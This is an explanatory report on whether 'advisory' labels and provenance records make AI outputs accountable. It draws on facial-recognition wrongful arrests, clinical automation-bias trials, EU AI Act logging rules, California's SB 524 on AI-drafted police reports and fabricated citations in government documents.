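*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation, found that at least 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by AI without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules. Officers often "confirmed" a match by comparing the faces themselves or by showing a witness a photo lineup.

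Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* describes the sample behind that finding. The reporters identified 75 departments that used the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. In 17 of the 40, the records were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. The 15 departments in the finding are therefore about two-thirds of the 23 with usable records. That share is high, but a department could be counted because of a single arrest, so it does not show that officers skipped the check in two-thirds of arrests.

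There are few known wrongful arrests. The ACLU counted 15 in the United States when it announced Dillon's suit in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). By September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project at New York University's law school put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which drew on a Fox News report.

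These counts cannot supply an error rate, because the number of arrests that began with a match is unknown. According to the original Dillon complaint, FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, but many searches lead nowhere, and others lead to the right person. The count of errors is also incomplete. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* relays the Post's finding that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, and a defendant who doesn't know about a match cannot complain about it. In Reno, Nevada, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a detective concluded that a colleague had wrongfully arrested a man flagged by a casino's system, and was ordered not to write a report about it. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of the system's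 alerts were false, but a former guard put the figure near 50%.

The counts also can't show whether police make more wrongful arrests with face recognition than they would without it, since witnesses misidentify people too. They do establish that a written advice-only policy is not enough to prevent wrongful arrests.

Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody over bank thefts in the neighbouring cities of Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Her suit alleges that both police departments saw the same facial recognition match, but that West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, while Fargo used it to obtain a warrant. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* adds that West Fargo held the software licence and had a policy against relying on a match alone. If the allegations are right, West Fargo treated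 the match as advisory and Fargo did not. Since both departments had the same match, the difference must come from how each one worked, though a single comparison cannot show exactly why.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Researchers can rarely tell from police records what an officer would have done without the match. In medicine, they can test how advice affects decisions by deliberately giving some clinicians wrong advice.

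*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. The errors affected three of the six cases, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Physicians in that group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the error-free group. The reported reduction was 14 percentage points, slightly more than the difference between these averages, presumably because of statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was also correct less often, by 18.3 points.

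This is close to a test of the advisory label because the doctors had training, did not have to consult the AI and could reject anything it suggested. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from misleading advice. With 44 participants, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

A larger experiment, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), did compare clinicians' decisions with and without AI, in treating acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to an AI that always gave an answer and 134 to one that abstained on some cases. When the AI was inaccurate, clinicians who always saw its answer chose the right treatment 50% of the time, significantly less often than when they worked alone. Those whose AI sometimes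 abstained did so 55% of the time, slightly less often than when they worked alone.

However, the AI's abstention made clinicians more likely to leave a patient who needed treatment untreated, perhaps because they took the lack of advice as reassurance. The increase appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI. Under any rule that hides untraceable output from users, a hospital that withholds a recommended dose because its provenance record is incomplete would need to make clear that the missing dose doesn't mean the patient needs no drug.

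Older radiology research found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut inexperienced radiologists' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%, and moderately experienced radiologists' share from 81.3% to 24.8%. The very experienced group's share fell least, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but even they rated most of these mammograms incorrectly.

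An AI that errs on 30% of cases would be a poor product, so these figures are of little use for estimating total harm in a clinic. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that used a real system's own errors. Pathologists diagnosed lung samples both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Only 12, or 0.2% of all assisted readings, had changed from right to wrong. Overall, diagnoses improved with AI more often than they worsened.

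Of the 120 unaided diagnoses, 81 were wrong, so at most 39 were right. In 12 of those, the pathologist switched to the AI's error. So when the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right unaided, human review failed at least 30% of the time. Some of these switches may be ordinary inconsistency, because pathologists also went from right to wrong in 20 cases without adopting an AI error. A good system can therefore benefit patients overall even if its human check is weak, and managers may mistake a low total of harm for evidence that reviewers are catching mistakes.

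Gaube and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people more clearly that advice comes from a machine. People wrote all the advice in the experiment, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. This suggests that an "AI-generated" notice does little to protect the reader.

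Making people distrust all AI advice would not be a good remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong support made people less accurate than they were alone. Professionals who ignored all AI advice would avoid the loss but give up the much larger gain, so they need to be able to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

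### Explanations and citations

There is limited experimental evidence that doctors judge an AI's answer better when they can see the reasons for it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, cites a randomised experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased AI. The advice made the clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written rationales can sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

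None of these experiments compared answers with and without citations, so they provide only indirect evidence about citations. Like an explanation, a citation can make an answer look researched just by being there. A doctor who sees "hospital guideline, section 4" beside the 400 mg may feel that somebody has already checked the dose. But unlike a generated rationale, a citation points to something outside the answer, so the doctor can open the guideline and may find that it contradicts the dose.

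Whether citations lead to more checking or only more trust should therefore depend on whether people open them, which depends on how much effort that takes. According to the medical education article, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. By that logic, a link that opens the exact paragraph beside this morning's kidney test should help more than a reference to a 90-page guideline. The link would do harm if doctors took it as a mark of quality and never clicked it, or if it led to a passage unrelated to the dose. A hospital could investigate this by logging how often its doctors open the sources before they accept a dose, and by testing whether they notice when a source contradicts it.

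### What seems to help

Having enough time to check an output may help keep it advisory, and FDA's exemption for reviewable software depends on it. Checking takes time. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but worked more slowly. But extra time does not guarantee a better check. O'Connell had more than seven months between the match and the warrant application. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites an experiment in which AI advice that repeated pathologists' mistaken estimates led them to stick to those estimates. Unexpectedly, time pressure weakened this effect.

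That experiment also complicates the popular proposal that people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. An independent first judgement should give someone who starts out right a reason to question a conflicting answer, but it offers less protection if they start out wrong and the AI makes the same mistake, appearing to confirm it. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This is a reason to use the AI, but it doesn't show that either order protects people from its errors.

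The first judgement also helps measure how often the AI leads a reviewer into error. The pathology trial could separate the 12 cases where a pathologist switched to the AI's wrong answer from the 81 where the pathologist had already made the same error only because it had recorded each unaided diagnosis. A hospital with only the final diagnoses would have counted 93 cases of agreement with a wrong AI and could not have told how many the AI had caused.

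Planting errors measures the same thing more directly. The Pakistani trial was in effect such a test, and a hospital could run a smaller version by putting wrong doses into simulated cases and counting how many its doctors catch. Drapeau's proposal to qualify reviewers in drug factories uses the same method. But the trials planted errors to study reliance, and they do not show whether regular testing makes people more careful with real patients. The safest claim is that managers can learn from testing whether the human check works. If the doctors catch few of the planted errors, the hospital should not label the output advisory.

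### When the label only moves blame

European data protection law already classifies an output by how people use it, not by its label. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the SCHUFA case (C‑634/21), the court held that a credit score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with that person. This applied even though the bank was formally free to disagree with the score. Such a decision is unlawful unless the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorises it.

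The court did not fix a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The near-automatic refusals that the German court had found show how often the bank agreed with the score, but the pathology trial shows that people can agree with an output that did not influence them. Better evidence would be what the bank decides when it assesses the applicant without the score, or when someone gives it a wrong score. The ruling does not govern American arrests or most hospital doses, but it is also useful to ask how strongly those decisions rely on an output. In the Dillon case the reliance seems clearly strong, since Dillon became a suspect only through the match and the lineup merely repeated it.

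In November 2026 an American judge, S. Chad Meredith, reached a similar result under the Constitution. He refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque in Kentucky. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective, at this stage, the immunity that often shields officials from such suits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge has not yet ruled on what happened.

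The police department in that case also had an advice-only policy. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective's sworn statement did not mention face recognition and said only that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools". Meredith saw good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had given a full account. A judge can discount a match only if the warrant application discloses it. Anyone who passes on an output therefore has to include its advisory status and enough of its provenance for the next person to assess it.

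Some places have replaced the general label with a rule about what police may do. As Yu and Wessler report, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup, and Indiana has a similar law. An officer can follow such a rule without understanding the software, and a supervisor can check compliance in the file. The rule prohibits the step that failed in Dillon's case, but its effect on wrongful arrests is hard to measure, for the same reasons that the number of such arrests is hard to interpret.

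An advisory label can change what people do if it names the independent evidence they need, gives them access to that evidence and lets a later reviewer see whether they used it. West Fargo's refusal to charge Lipps suggests that people can also simply take the label seriously. Otherwise, the label's main effect may be to settle in advance who is at fault. The Pinellas office could answer Dillon's suit by pointing to its warnings and blaming the officer. A vendor whose dosing assistant carries the notice "for decision support only" could likewise blame a doctor who accepted 400 mg, even if the screen never showed which kidney test the assistant had used.

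## What must a provenance record contain to support an audit?

If the hospital and its vendor disagree about who was at fault for a 400 mg dose, they need a record made at the time that shows which kidney test the assistant had read, what appeared on the screen and what the doctor changed. A provenance record can support an audit if an outsider can use it to reconstruct what the system received, rerun or re-check the step, find every decision that a fault affected, and name the people responsible. The laws that require such records usually cover only some of these tasks.

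### What each job needs

An auditor needs all the text that went into the model, including the standing instructions that the vendor adds to every request and the doctor never sees. If the patient's file can change, a link to it is not enough, and the hospital has to store a copy of the values or keep every earlier version of the file. Suppose the file gave the patient's weight as 80 kg when the assistant ran, and a nurse corrected it to 64 kg an hour later. An auditor who follows the link will find 64 kg and will not understand how the assistant arrived at 400 mg.

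Rerunning a step means sending the same input to the same version of the model with the same settings, so the record must identify all three. Re-checking means working out whether the output follows from the input, which an auditor can do without the model. If the guideline prescribes 5 mg per kilogram for this patient's kidney function, a weight of 80 kg gives a dose of 400 mg, so the error is in the weight rather than in the assistant. A rerun is better for testing causes, because the auditor can replace 80 kg with 64 kg and see whether the proposed dose falls to 320 mg.

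To find every decision that a fault affected, a safety team has to search from the faulty component to the outputs that depended on it. Even detailed records do not allow this search unless they identify the same component in the same way. Each guideline, model and set of instructions therefore needs an identifier that changes whenever its content does.

The record must identify the people who approved and changed the system, as well as the doctor who clicked "accept". Ojewale and colleagues want audit trails to include approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside the technical data. In one of their hypothetical cases, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank releases its assistant to only some customers at first and may apply emergency fixes, so investigators cannot infer from the date alone which version a customer used. They also need to know who approved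 that version. The hospital would likewise need to know who approved the current guideline, who last changed the assistant's instructions and who extended its use to another ward. These facts rarely change from one output to the next, so each output's record can hold version numbers, and a separate change log can hold each version's contents and approvals.

### A full record for one dose

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general data model for provenance records with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as version 12 of a guideline. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities, such as a run of an AI model. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. PROV connects these through named relations such as "used", "was generated by", "was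 derived from", "was associated with" and "acted on behalf of".

A full record for the dose example might contain the following, with all details invented.

| Part of the record | Entry | PROV type |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data snapshot | Kidney clearance 45 ml/min, sample taken 5 March, 06:10; weight 80 kg, entered 11 January | Entity |
| Retrieved guideline | Antibiotic guideline, version 12, table 2, with the text as retrieved | Entity |
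| Instructions | Vendor's standing instructions, version 31; the doctor's request | Entity |
| Model version | Developer's model of 14 January; vendor's software, release 5.2 | Entity |
| Settings | Temperature 0; at most five retrieved passages | Entity |
| Model run | 5 March, 08:42, run 88213 | Activity |
| Output | 400 mg every 24 hours, with all the text on the screen | Entity |
| Reviewer | Dr Lind, acting for the hospital | Agent |
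| Review | 08:44 to 08:51; Dr Lind opened table 2 and had the patient weighed | Activity |
| Edit | 400 mg changed to 320 mg, because the patient weighs 64 kg | Activity |
| Final order | 320 mg every 24 hours, sent to the pharmacy at 08:52 | Entity |

The relations turn this list into a graph. An investigator can trace the order back through the edit, the output and the run to the weight entered in January. A safety team can trace version 12 of the guideline forward to every run that used it and every order that followed. The record also preserves a near miss. If the hospital kept only the final order, nobody would learn that the assistant had relied on a weight nearly two months old, and another doctor might miss the same error with the next patient whose weight is outdated.

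PROV would allow the hospital to list the assistant as an agent too. This is harmless if the hospital also records on whose behalf the assistant ran, since software cannot answer an investigator's questions. PROV does not determine how much to record, so a file containing only the statement that an order was derived from a model run would be valid PROV but almost useless to the hospital.

### Recalling a faulty guideline

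Suppose that, in table 2 of version 12, the row for patients with a clearance of 20 to 39 ml/min gave a dosing interval of 24 hours instead of 48, and that the hospital noticed the misprint after nine days. Its assistant produces 200 outputs a day across all drugs and wards, so 9 × 200 = 1,800 outputs might be affected. The number staff must review depends on what the hospital logged. For the table, suppose also that 60 of the outputs drew on table 2 and that 14 of those concerned patients in the faulty row.

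| What the hospital logged for each output | Cases to review | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the assistant produced it | 1,800 | 300 hours |
| The retrieved passages | 60 | 10 hours |
| The retrieved passages and the kidney test | 14 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

Five people working eight-hour days would need seven and a half days for the full review, while some patients would still be receiving the drug twice as often as they should. Without retrieval logs, the hospital could narrow the search to patients prescribed this antibiotic, but it would miss any case where the assistant applied the table to a related drug.

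A search of the retrieval log will include some unaffected patients, because a retrieved passage need not have influenced the answer. The search can also miss affected patients, which is the more dangerous error. For example, a doctor may have copied the assistant's advice into a note, and two days later the assistant may have read that note, rather than the table, when it proposed the next dose. To find that patient, the hospital needs a record that the note was derived from an earlier output. Affected patients are even harder to find if a fault in the search program stopped it from returning table 2, because no affected output would carry the table's identifier. The hospital would then need to know which version of the search program ran and everything it returned.

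The nine-day figure also comes from a record of when version 12 went live. If nobody logged that date, each day of uncertainty about it adds 200 outputs to the audit.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require AI systems that the act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risky situations and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

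For most systems, Article 12 describes these purposes without listing any fields, so the text allows two readings. A vendor could argue that start times, errors and version changes are enough. A hospital could reply that nobody can identify a risky dose without knowing which guideline the assistant retrieved.

It is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes police searches for a face in a database. Those logs must contain at least:

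- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. Under such rules, the log of the search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida would have identified the database, but not necessarily the other candidates or their scores.

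Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for harm that emerges slowly. More than seven months passed between the match in Dillon's case and the warrant application, so a police force that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them before anyone arrested him. Article 26(10) reduces this risk by requiring police to document each such search in the case file. The act has no equivalent rule for hospitals, and a patient may not connect hearing loss with an antibiotic until much later. Providers must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor could still have a full description of the assistant's design after the logs of what it did have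 been deleted.

Both retention duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If the vendor runs the assistant on its own servers, the hospital may have no logs to keep. An authority can demand the vendor's logs with a reasoned request. The vendor needs a written agreement with the developer of the underlying model that gives it the information and access required to comply.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2027 for products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language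 models, still gives the August 2026 date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A dosing assistant that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028 date. Its logging duties might also be reduced, because the amended act lets the Commission limit requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

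The regulation's preamble cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standard for logs is ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, which sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In June ISO listed the standard as under publication, with up to seven weeks of production work left, and the German standards body DIN refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The EU is preparing its own version, which iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists for publication on 14 June 2027, less than six months before the first logging duties begin. Vendors that design their logs before then will have to choose the fields largely by their own judgement.

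### What drug makers expect of a record

Drug manufacturing has an older and stricter standard for trustworthy records. Inspectors expect data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). The extended version, ALCOA+, also requires data to be complete, consistent, enduring and available. These principles apply to paper notebooks and laboratory instruments as well as software, and they are easy to apply to AI output.

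An attributable entry identifies who or what created it, and when. In a case like the drug maker Purolea's, the record should show that an AI agent wrote the entry and that nobody reviewed it. Naming only the employee who filed it would be misleading. A contemporaneous entry is made at the time of the event, which rules out asking the model a month later why it proposed 400 mg. An accurate entry matches what happened, even if the dose it records was wrong.

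The original is the first capture of the data, or a true copy of it. For an AI system, this is the output before anyone edited it. A complete record also includes discarded results. Inspectors look for these because a laboratory can repeat a failed test until it passes and then report only the pass. Someone using a language model can do much the same by pressing "regenerate" until the answer suits them. If the hospital's log contained only the accepted answer, an auditor could not tell whether the assistant had proposed three other doses before 400 mg.

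Legible and enduring records remain readable for as long as anyone may need them. A log that only the vendor's software can open would no longer meet this requirement when the hospital changes vendors. ALCOA sets a high standard for each entry but does not specify which entries an AI system should make, so a hospital could follow it and still never log a retrieved guideline.

### AI-drafted police reports in California

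California has gone further than the EU in specifying which records to keep, but only for police reports drafted by AI. Its law SB 524, in effect since January 2026 according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, covers reports drafted from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Such a report can help put someone in jail, so it matters whether a sentence in it came from the officer or the software.

When the legislature took up the bill, the best-known product of this kind did not keep the records needed to answer that question. Axon, a maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated the product in 2025. It found that the draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text into the department's system and closed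 the window. An Axon product manager said that the company did not store the draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". If a report described a suspect making a threatening gesture, nobody could later establish whether the officer had seen it or the software had inferred it from the conversation.

Departments also struggled to find the reports that had used the software, which they would need to do if they discovered a fault in it. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, but only because staff could search for the words "Draft One" in a standard disclosure that each report contained. Axon itself tracked which reports used the product.

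California's SB 524 requires part of this record for police reports written with AI. Each report must name every AI program used, state that AI wrote all or part of it, and carry the signature of an officer who has verified the facts, according to the bill's text in *California SB 524*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video and audio footage behind the report. Lawmakers narrowed the audit trail requirements before passing the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025).

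Keeping the first draft lets a defence lawyer compare it with the signed report and see everything the officer added, removed or left alone, without needing a log of each keystroke. But the law does not require a record of the model version or of the instructions Axon gives the model. If one version of Draft One turned out to invent threats, a department that complied fully might be unable to tell which reports that version had drafted.

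When the governor signed the law, EFF pointed out that departments would have to save the drafts themselves, stop using Draft One, or get Axon to change it. Axon changed it. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a feature announced for December 2025 that lets US police departments keep the original draft. The guide also describes a report showing how everyone in a department has used Draft One, an overview that EFF had not found in the earlier documentation.

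The new feature is off by default, and Axon still does not save the versions between the first draft and the final text. A department can have drafts deleted automatically along with the recordings they came from. SB 524 ties how long a draft must be kept to the report rather than the recording, so that setting could put a California department in breach. Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than evidence.

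A larger gap is that Axon does not store the extra details officers can type or dictate before Draft One writes a report. The software works these notes into the text, but Axon's logs show only whether the officer provided any. The "original AI draft" may therefore contain the officer's account, rewritten by the model, and a reader cannot separate that account from what the model took from the audio or made up. Officers can also generate a draft without a recording. SB 524 does not clearly require departments to keep the notes, whether or not there is a recording.

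In November 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, ruled on two cases in which the record did not show how far the police report relied on AI. In a drink-driving case, he could not find probable cause and released the suspect. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that the trooper had disclosed using Truleo and had stated that the facts came solely from the trooper's own account. That account was not in the file, so Fenzel could not judge how much of the narrative the AI had written. In the other case, which involved Draft One, he found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the report did not explain how far the officer had relied on AI. He rejected the most serious charge for a separate reason, a lack of supporting facts.

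Police in that case said they knew of no other commissioner in the court who had raised such concerns, so the rulings may reflect one official's view. His reasoning is still sound. Both officers had disclosed their use of AI, but that gave him nothing to check. A retained draft would have helped in the Draft One case, and he needed the trooper's original words in the drink-driving case.

### Limits of a complete record

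Even a complete record may refer to a model that its developer has since altered or withdrawn. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers update models, safety layers and instructions after release, while the organisations using them change the documents and prompts. The system that a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later. A version name is useful only if the developer guarantees that whatever it refers to will not change. The hospital can ask its vendor for this guarantee, notice before a model is withdrawn and a period of access afterwards. Without them, an auditor can still re-check the dose from the stored inputs but cannot rerun the step.

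Running the same model again does not guarantee the same answer either, even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of a sum, and a server may change that order depending on how many requests it handles together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and all the text that follows may change.

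An auditor who reruns the model once and gets a dose of 320 mg has therefore not shown that the log is false. Repeated runs are more informative. If 60 out of 100 runs give the logged 400 mg, the log is plausible. If none do, the model's chance of giving that answer is probably below about 3%, by a rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of runs), and the auditor should suspect that the record is wrong or incomplete.

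Privacy limits what a hospital should keep. A full dose record contains a patient's health data and a minute-by-minute account of a doctor's work. European data protection law restricts how long organisations may hold personal data, and it overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum. The act also requires police to stop a face search they have already begun if a judge or other authority refuses permission for it. They must then delete the personal data linked to the search, which may include the evidence of whom the software picked out. Records can also be deleted as a side effect of other work. When a police department using Axon's records system redacts a report to seal part of a case, the system deletes the entire original AI draft unless someone has downloaded it first.

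The hospital can reduce the conflict by storing different parts of the record in different places. Times, version numbers and guideline identifiers reveal little about a patient, so the hospital could keep them for years in a general log. The kidney test and weight could stay in the patient's medical file, under the retention rules that already apply there. If the hospital later deleted these files, it could still count the outputs that had used a faulty guideline, but could no longer tell which patients had received them.

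Some systems store a hash in place of the data. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string, and even a small change to the file produces a different string. If the hospital still has version 12 of the guideline, a matching hash shows that this is the text the assistant retrieved. A hash cannot be turned back into the original file, so the hospital cannot use it to recover a guideline it has deleted.

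Hashes also protect privacy less than they appear to. There are only about 200 plausible adult weights in whole kilograms, so anyone with the hash of a weight can hash all 200 and see which one matches, unless the hospital mixed in secret random data first. Linking hashes into a chain and signing them can reveal whether anyone has altered a log, but not whether the weight was recorded correctly. If the hospital deletes the kidney test and keeps only its hash, the log will pass every integrity check, but auditors still won't be able to trace the 400 mg dose.

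## Do citations and stated reasoning show where an output came from?

Citations and stated reasoning are not enough to show where an output came from, because a model usually generates them the same way it generates the answer. Suppose the hospital's assistant adds "antibiotic guideline, table 2" to its proposed dose of 400 mg. The table may not exist, it may not support 400 mg for this patient, or it may support the dose without having influenced the answer. The doctor can check for the first two problems by opening the guideline, but finding out whether the table influenced the answer requires an experiment on the model.

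### Does the source exist?

In May 2025 the White House published the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) report on chronic illness in children, written by a commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. It cited more than 500 sources. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of them did not appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to a real journal and to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told NOTUS she had not written it.

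A language model can invent a reference because it predicts what a plausible title, author and journal would look like. The main clue that this happened in the White House MAHA report is the word "oaicite" in some of its web addresses, a marker left by OpenAI's software. Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprinted Washington Post story, also found that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. The markers are strong evidence that somebody collected references with an OpenAI product, but they do not show who did so, what that person asked, or whether the seven invented references came from the same source.

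The White House blamed "formatting issues" and declined to say whether the commission had used AI. It replaced two of the seven references with real studies by the same authors and five with entirely different ones (Kennard and Manto, 2025, *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*). This corrected the reference list but didn't show where the claims came from, since a study found afterwards cannot be a claim's original source.

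Kennedy's department, HHS, had similar trouble in 2026 with its funding notices for teenage pregnancy programmes, which required grantees to teach "body literacy" and cited seven articles. A lawyer for the organisations that sued could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and three had titles resembling those of articles in other journals. In its opinion, the U.S. District Court (2026) in Washington called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This was an inference from the errors, not from any record of how HHS wrote the notices. *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from applying the new policy until a final ruling. The citations were one of several reasons for the order, along with vague terms and requirements that HHS had not explained.

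An invented fact can enter a safety-relevant decision without any reference, as happened in England. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised a local safety group to bar Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from a football match in Birmingham. The force's written report mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. When interviewed, the chief constable denied that the force had used AI for the report, but another interviewee traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search, according to a letter from the chief inspector of police, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The chief constable later admitted to MPs that the error came from Copilot, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports, and by 16 January 2026 he had retired.

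The group gave its original advice eight days before it received the report, so the invented match cannot explain that advice. Cooke also found several exaggerations in the report that nobody attributed to AI. But the group had meant to use the report to consider the ban afresh, and parts of the report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. The provenance of information from people was poor too. An officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of a meeting with Dutch police, and Cooke could not establish what the Dutch police had said.

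Other governments have had to act on invented references. South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026 because at least six of its 67 sources were fabricated, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for an Australian government report that contained invented papers and a made-up quotation from a judge, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

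Software can catch many invented references by looking up the title and identifier, but it will not catch a real source that is unrelated to the claim.

### Does the source support the claim?

Both American cases also had that problem. The MAHA report cited a review as showing that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but one of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that the review had not examined therapy. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), HHS cited an article to support a claim about "adolescent sexual decision-making", but the closest real match was a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners.

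In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often cited sources fail to support medical answers. They put 800 medical questions to seven language models. Their software split each answer into statements and used a language model to judge whether the cited sources supported each one, covering about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors' independent assessments backed up these results.

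An unsupported claim may still be true, and newer models may cite more accurately. Reviewers should check each claim in an answer rather than the answer as a whole. For example, "400 mg every 24 hours" contains two claims, and a guideline table could support the amount but not the interval.

### Did the source influence the answer?

A model may cite a real source that supports its claim even though the source had no effect on the answer. For example, it might have gotten a recommended dose from elsewhere and added a guideline because answers of this kind normally cite one.

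The removal test checks for influence. Software deletes one document from the stored input, runs the same model again, and compares the probability of the original answer before and after. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. The influence *I* of a document *d* can then be written as

*I*(*d*) = ln *P*(answer | all documents) − ln *P*(answer | all documents except *d*).

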